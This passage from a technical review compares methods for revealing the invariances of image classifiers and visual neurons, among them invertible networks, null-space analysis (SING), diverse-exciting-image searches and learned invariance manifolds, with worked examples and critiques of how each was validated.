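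The grids have the advantage of showing a gradual change that starts from a real digit, which neither search is designed to do. But a metamer search could test a grid if it started from one of the grid's matched images instead of noise. It would use the layer's real filters and try to restore the original image's real activations. Where the layer is approximately linear, this would undo the part of the change that the layer detects and leave the rest.

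In the two-pixel example, profile matching moved the image from (1, 1) to (0.925, 0.966). A search with the original filter would then move it to about (0.999, 1.003), almost back to the start, so nearly all of the change affected the filter's output. If a digit in a grid kept its new slant after the same kind of search, and the activations matched closely, the layer would be ignoring that slant.

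## Describing the whole set of equivalent images

For the two-pixel filter (2, 1), a single number c, the brightness of the first pixel, identifies every image that produces a response of 3. The image is (c, 3 − 2c), and each value of c gives a different image in the equivalence set. Such a description is called a parameterization. Kilcher and colleagues wanted one for a trained network, but their code controls filters, so each new value of the code requires a search for an image. In later methods, the adjustable numbers control the information that a layer discards, or the images directly.

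### An invertible network for the discarded information

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, start from two descriptions of the same image x. One consists of a layer's activations, Φ(x), which leave things out. The other is nearly complete and comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder E compresses the image into a short code, s = E(x), and a decoder D redraws the image from it. In most of their experiments s has 128 numbers. It covers both what the layer keeps and what it discards, and a third network, t, separates the two:

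v = t(s | Φ(x)) and s = t⁻¹(v | Φ(x))

The bar means that t receives the activations as an extra input. The vector v should contain only what the activations omit.

The network t has to be invertible, so Rombach and colleagues build it from 20 blocks that are easy to invert, shuffling the numbers between blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, s₁ and s₂, and replaces s₁ with s₁·A + B, where ordinary networks compute A and B from s₂ and the activations. Because s₂ hasn't changed, we can recover the original s₁ by computing A and B again, subtracting B and dividing by A. The block then changes s₂ in the same way, using the new s₁.

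Training aims to give v a standard normal distribution, whatever the activations are. Knowing the activations then provides no information about v. The probability density of a code, given the activations, factorizes into

p(s | Φ(x)) = p(v) · |det ∂t/∂s|

where the determinant measures how much t stretches the space around s. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping constants gives the loss, averaged over training images:

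½‖t(E(x) | Φ(x))‖² − log |det ∂t/∂s|

The first term pulls v towards zero. The second stops t from simply shrinking every code to zero.

To produce equivalent images, one records Φ(x), draws random values of v, and decodes each t⁻¹(v | Φ(x)). Each picture requires a single pass through t and D, without gradient descent. The layer keeps the information that stays the same in all the pictures and discards what varies.

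### Why the samples match only approximately

A small example shows how closely we can expect the samples to match. Suppose s consists of two independent standard normal variables, s₁ and s₂, and the layer outputs only their sum, y. Let a = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and b = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The layer's output determines a and contains no information about b, so v should be b.

But t turns two numbers into two numbers, so v needs another entry. The only quantity left for that entry to hold is a − y/√2, which is always zero. Multiplying zero by ever larger factors leaves the first term of the loss unchanged and lowers the second without limit, so training would break down. Rombach and colleagues prevent this by adding random noise to the encoder's code.

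With noise of standard deviation 0.1, t can use v₁ = (a − y/√2)/0.1 and v₂ ≈ b. The entries of the code (1, 1) sum to 2. Setting v to (0, 1) gives (1.71, 0.29), which also sums to 2, but setting it to (1, 0) gives (1.07, 1.07), which sums to 2.14. Changing v₂ therefore moves the code within its equivalence set, while changing v₁ moves it slightly out of the set. In general v has as many entries as s, so sampling it produces near matches at best, and only running each picture through the original layer would show how close they are.

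Rombach and colleagues don't report such a test in their main text. They measure how natural the pictures look using the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. For pictures generated from AlexNet's final output, the distance was 27.4, compared with 352.6 for a decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox that returns one image per set of activations. For an earlier convolutional layer, the two methods were almost equal, at 23.6 and 25.2.

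### Coloured digits and a face recognizer

The experiment closest to the MNIST grids used digits with random colours for the ink and the background. Rombach and colleagues trained SqueezeNet, a small classifier, to name the digit, and examined one of its last layers at 20 points during training. A further invertible network rearranged s into separate groups of numbers for the digit, the ink colour and the background colour. It learned these groups from pairs of images that shared one of the three properties. *Making Sense of CNNs* gives the share of the variation in each group that the layer's activations explained:

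| Training steps | Digit | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.6% | 38.4% |
| 36,000 | 36.1% | 2.8% |

At 4,000 steps, images sampled for the same activations showed different digits. At 36,000 steps, the digit stayed the same and the background changed. The network had already discarded most of the colour by this layer, though it could have kept it until the final step and ignored it there. The 36.1% is far below 100% even though the sampled digits no longer changed, so these percentages are better for comparing stages of training than for judging how much information a layer retains.

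The method also showed that FaceNet, a face-recognition network, is not invariant to glasses, although it should be, since people take them off. Pictures sampled from every layer kept the person's glasses. Replacing only the glasses factor in a face moved FaceNet's output by an average distance of 1.00, compared with 0.83 for a smile and 0.87 for hair colour.

Rombach and colleagues measured the share of the variance in s that comes from v, which is about one half in the two-number example. In ResNet-101, the share was 11.8% near the input, 7.2% in a later convolutional layer, 49.6% close to the end and 84.8% at the class scores. The overall rise fits the idea that deep layers discard more.

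However, the initial fall can't be a property of the classifier, because the later layer computes its activations from the earlier ones and can't contain information they lack. The difference is also much larger than the reported errors of 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points. A likely cause is that t receives the activations through a small network that condenses them and loses some information. So v contains what the classifier discards plus whatever t failed to use, and variation in the pictures may reflect either.

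### Samples from other generators

A diffusion model can replace the invertible network. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained one to generate pictures from a network's feature vector, and generated several pictures for each vector. They then ran the pictures through the original network and checked which photograph had the most similar features. For a network trained with the DINO method, the photograph that supplied the vector came first almost every time, with a mean rank of 1.00 in a test of 50,000 samples. This check is useful but only relative, because a sample can be closer to its own photograph than to any other and still differ from it in ways the network detects.

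Bordes and colleagues studied self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. These networks are trained to give similar outputs for altered copies of a photograph, such as crops or recoloured versions. Pictures generated from the main network's features kept the object's scale and the background colours, although people often assume that these features are invariant to such changes. The invariance was mostly in the projector, a small extra network that sits on top during training and is usually discarded afterwards. Simple classifiers were also about 10 percentage points more accurate with the main network's features than with the projector's output. A training objective can therefore encourage an invariance without determining which layer will have it.

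Generators trained as GANs have a different weakness, in that they may never show a subtle invariance if the discriminator hasn't learned to detect that kind of variation. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) gave such a generator an image's class scores together with random noise, then changed only the noise. The pictures often flipped from left to right but not upside down, and small changes of pose, size and position were common. Rombach and colleagues' loss offers some protection against missing invariances, because it rises steeply whenever t gives a real training image a very low probability. Details that the autoencoder can't redraw will still be missing from every picture.

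Unlike the latent code of a filter generator, v changes the image while the classifier keeps its trained weights, so any failure to match comes from t and the decoder. Like the coordinates of the filter code, those of v have no inherent meaning. Rombach and colleagues could name the digit and colour factors only because they supplied pairs of images that defined them.

### Exact equivalence in the last layer

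Where a layer is linear, no approximation is necessary. A classifier's last layer usually multiplies a vector of features, f, by a matrix of weights, W, to get the class scores. Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, apply the null-space rule from the two-pixel layer to these features. Adding any vector ν from the null space of W leaves the class scores unchanged:

W(f + ν) = Wf

A network with three features and two classes might have weights (1, 0, 1) for one class and (0, 1, 1) for the other. The vector ν = (1, 1, −1) gives a score of zero for both classes. The features f = (2, 1, 0) produce the scores 2 and 1, and so do f + ν = (3, 2, −1) and f − ν = (1, 0, 1).

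The method, SING (Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry), usually removes the entire null-space part of f. In the example, that part is ν, which leaves f̃ = (1, 0, 1). For a real network, singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, finds the null space. ResNet50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on its scores.

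To find out what the removed part means, Yadid and colleagues translate both vectors into the space of CLIP, a network that turns pictures and captions into vectors and gives matching ones similar directions. The translator, T, is a linear map, fitted for each classifier so that T(f) comes close to CLIP's own vector for the same photograph. Two angles then summarize the change:

- The attribute score is AS = ∠(T(f), text) − ∠(T(f̃), text), where the text is usually "an image of a" followed by the correct class. A positive score means that the removal brought the features closer to the text.
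- The image score is IS = ∠(T(f), T(f̃)), which measures how far the features moved in any direction.

Suppose T(f) points 30° to one side of the text. If T(f̃) points 35° to the same side, AS is −5° and IS is 5°. If it points 35° to the opposite side, AS is still −5° but IS is 65°. A good classifier should allow the second case, since much about the picture has changed but its fit to the class name hardly has. The magnitude of AS can never exceed IS.

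### Comparing five classifiers

Yadid and colleagues applied this to 10,000 feature vectors from each of five networks trained on ImageNet. DinoViT, a vision transformer pretrained with self-supervision, had the highest ratio of IS to AS, and ResNeXt101 had the lowest. DinoViT's attribute score was below 1° for most classes. ResNet50's scores were larger and varied more, with porcupines and sports cars among the classes that lost the most. They conclude that ResNet50 leaves information about the class in its null space, where the last layer can't use it.

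In another test, they added a null-space vector to the features of sports cars instead of removing anything. They chose the vector to move the features towards the text "an image of a jellyfish", with a step just large enough to make IS equal to 40°. The class scores stayed the same throughout. The table shows how much the angle to the jellyfish text changed.

| Classifier | Change towards "jellyfish" |
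|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 12.4° |
| ResNet50 | 12.0° |
| ResNeXt101 | 11.2° |
| BiTResNet | 9.2° |
| DinoViT | 5.0° |

DinoViT's small number of features may be a simpler explanation for at least part of its low value, which Yadid and colleagues read as resistance to manipulation. Their code gives DinoViT 1,024 features, so with 1,000 classes its null space may have only 24 dimensions. A random direction would keep about 15% of its length when projected into 24 of 1,024 dimensions, but about 72% when projected into 1,048 of 2,048. DinoViT would therefore be harder to steer even if its training had done nothing to protect class information. Comparing networks with null spaces of equal size would separate the two explanations.

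The translator also adds uncertainty. In a check on 2,000 images, the linear translator's output had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with CLIP's real vectors, or an angle of about 27°, more than twice the largest change in the table. Much of this error should cancel because f and f̃ pass through the same translator, but only for the part they share. Their difference lies entirely in the null space, but one of the main validation tests, which found a correlation of 0.97 between classification accuracy before and after translation, used features without their null-space part. It is somewhat reassuring that replacing CLIP with another vision-language model, EVA02, preserved the order of the five classifiers.

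SING covers one linear layer, and its guarantee applies only to feature vectors. The vector (3, 2, −1) in the example couldn't occur in a network whose features come out of a ReLU, because a ReLU never outputs negative values. Yadid and colleagues also use UnCLIP, an image generator, to make pictures from the translated vectors. These pictures illustrate the vectors but don't invert them exactly, and the researchers don't base any measurements on them. A generated picture of a jellyfish isn't evidence that the classifier would give a jellyfish the scores of a sports car.

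### Dissimilar images that excite one unit

A whole layer may have few equivalent images or none, but a single unit has many. Cadena and colleagues looked for them by optimizing a batch of images together. If r(x) is the unit's response to image x, their search maximizes

Σ r(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

P is the probability that PixelCNN++, a model of natural pictures, assigns to the image, and d is the distance between two images in the activations of the preceding layer. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, so the search always pushes the closest pair apart.

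Measuring the smallest difference between any two images, rather than the average, favors sets that cover the whole range. Suppose a unit responds to stripes of a certain width wherever they fall, so their position, called their phase, can be anywhere from 0° to 360°. Of six images, three could share one phase and three the opposite phase, or all six could spread out evenly. The average difference in phase is 108° in both cases, but the smallest is 0° for the two clusters and 60° for the even spread.

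Repeating an ordinary search from different random starts doesn't find the whole set of equivalent images. Cadena and colleagues simulated a unit that kept at least 80% of its peak response at every phase but had one slightly preferred position. Without the distance term, four of six searches ended at that position, so the unit looked selective although it was nearly invariant. With a suitable weight λ on the distance term, the images spread evenly over all phases.

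For real networks, λ was the largest value that kept the average response above 90% of its maximum. In one layer of VGG-19 with 256 units, this made the smallest distance between images at least twice as large as without the distance term, and up to 100 times as large for some units. The images varied much less for units in a copy of the network with random weights, so training had produced the invariance. The MNIST grids were not compared with a random-weight network in this way.

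To measure phase invariance, they generated a texture larger than the unit's field of view and optimized it so that every crop would excite the unit. A phase-invariant unit responds to these crops about as strongly as to its best images. VGG-19 had a number of such units, but the corresponding layers of ResNet-50 had almost none, and responses to crops there were much weaker. Both networks were trained on ImageNet and were about equally accurate, so learning to classify its photographs doesn't require phase-invariant units in the early layers.

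### Testing the images in living mice

Cadena and colleagues took the idea of phase invariance from neuroscience, where "complex cells" in the visual cortex respond to stripes in any position. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, adapted the search to real neurons. Gradient descent can't run through a brain, so they used convolutional networks as a substitute. They recorded thousands of neurons with a microscope while showing awake mice 5,100 photographs, then trained the networks overnight to predict each neuron's responses. On photographs kept out of training, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after correcting for noise.

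They then used the predictive network to find each neuron's most exciting image, followed by 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible in their pixels while keeping the predicted response to at least 85% of the maximum. The next day, they showed these images to the same neurons.

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat less than predicted. Two sets of control images were chosen to be closer to the best image than any of the 20 varied images were. Random alterations of the best image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and similar-looking pieces of photographs produced 63%. Some small changes to the best image therefore reduced the neurons' responses more than larger changes in other directions did. Most of these tests used neurons for which the model had found very diverse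 images, but a random sample of reliable neurons gave consistent results.

A simple classifier could still distinguish the varied images using the activity of the neurons recorded in the mice's visual cortex. It identified which of two such images the mouse was seeing with a median accuracy of 80%, where guessing would give 50%. A change that barely affects one neuron's response can therefore still be detected from the responses of its neighbours. The same is true of artificial networks, as in the example of the filters (2, 1) and (1, 2) at the start, so we can infer little about what a layer discards from the invariances of one unit.

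Many neurons required a fixed pattern in one part of the area they respond to but accepted any piece of a particular texture in the other part. Neither stripes nor whole textures describe this form of invariance. Ding and colleagues tested it by building images that combined a fixed pattern with varying pieces of texture. These produced 86% of the response to the freely optimized images, whereas images made entirely of texture produced 31%. A person can understand this parameterization because only the choice of texture piece varies. However, it came after the search, and nobody would have known to try it without first seeing the 20 dissimilar images.

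### From separate images to a continuous code

A batch of 20 images leaves gaps, and blending two of them may give an image that no longer excites the unit. *Learning invariance manifolds of visual sensory neurons* (Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues) therefore introduces a network trained to produce a continuous family of exciting images, and *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach further. The network takes a pixel's position and an angle between 0° and 360°, and returns the pixel's brightness. Running it for all pixels at one angle gives an image. As the angle increases from 0° to 360°, the image changes gradually and then returns to the first one.

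Training rewards images that strongly excite the chosen neuron, and it rewards similarity between images from neighbouring angles and differences between images from distant ones. For a neuron that is invariant to phase, the angle should come to control the position of the stripes. Kilcher and colleagues had a similar aim, but here the code produces the image directly and the model of the neuron never changes.

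Bashiri and colleagues also use the learned images to compare neurons. They shift, rotate, scale or shear one neuron's images to excite another neuron as much as possible. The outcome can depend on which neuron's images are used. Images learned for a neuron that responds to only one phase will excite a phase-invariant neuron, but most of the phase-invariant neuron's images won't excite the first. In a model of neurons in macaque visual cortex, this comparison recovered the known simple and complex cells along with other groups.

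Varying one angle traces a single loop of images. If a unit tolerates changes in ten independent directions, a loop or a two-coordinate grid covers only a small part of the equivalent images. Ding and colleagues tried versions with one and two coordinates and got images resembling those from their own search, which suggests that, for the neurons they examined, the result didn't depend on the method.

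### Where each method gets its guarantee

| Method | Held fixed | What the code controls | Source of natural appearance | Equivalence in the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter generator | One activation profile | A layer's filters | The prior and the starting digit | Needs a check |
| Invertible network (Rombach and colleagues) | A layer's activations | The information they omit | An autoencoder trained on images | Approximate, needs a check |
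| SING (Yadid and colleagues) | The class scores | Null-space part of the last features | An image generator, for illustration only | Exact for features, unknown for pictures |
| Diverse images (Cadena and colleagues) | A high response of one unit | No code, only a batch | A model of natural pictures | The search measures the response |
| Learned loop (Bashiri and colleagues) | A high response of one unit | Position on the loop | Limits on contrast and fine detail | Training measures the response |

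The last two methods have the simplest evidence, because they optimize the same quantity their claims are about. This isn't enough for living neurons, because the search measures a model's response, so Ding and colleagues had to test the results in the animal. Metamers and Stretch-and-Squeeze also measure the trained network directly, but they return separate images without a code that connects them.

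The invertible network is the most general method because it describes a whole layer, works for any image of the kind it was trained on, and draws samples in proportion to how common they are. It is the best choice for finding out what a layer usually discards, as long as someone checks the samples by running them back through the layer. It is a poorer choice for finding rare faults, such as a 4 that has become a 9 without any change in the activations, because the training images contain few such examples for it to learn from.

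The learned loop could also be adapted to the digit classifier. Training would penalize any difference between the generated image's activations at a given layer and those of a chosen digit, instead of rewarding a high response from one unit. The classifier's filters would stay fixed. Changing the angle would then move the digit through images that produce nearly the same activations, and the remaining mismatch could be shown next to each one. In an early layer that discards almost nothing, few other images would match the digit's activations, so either the images would barely change or the mismatch would grow.
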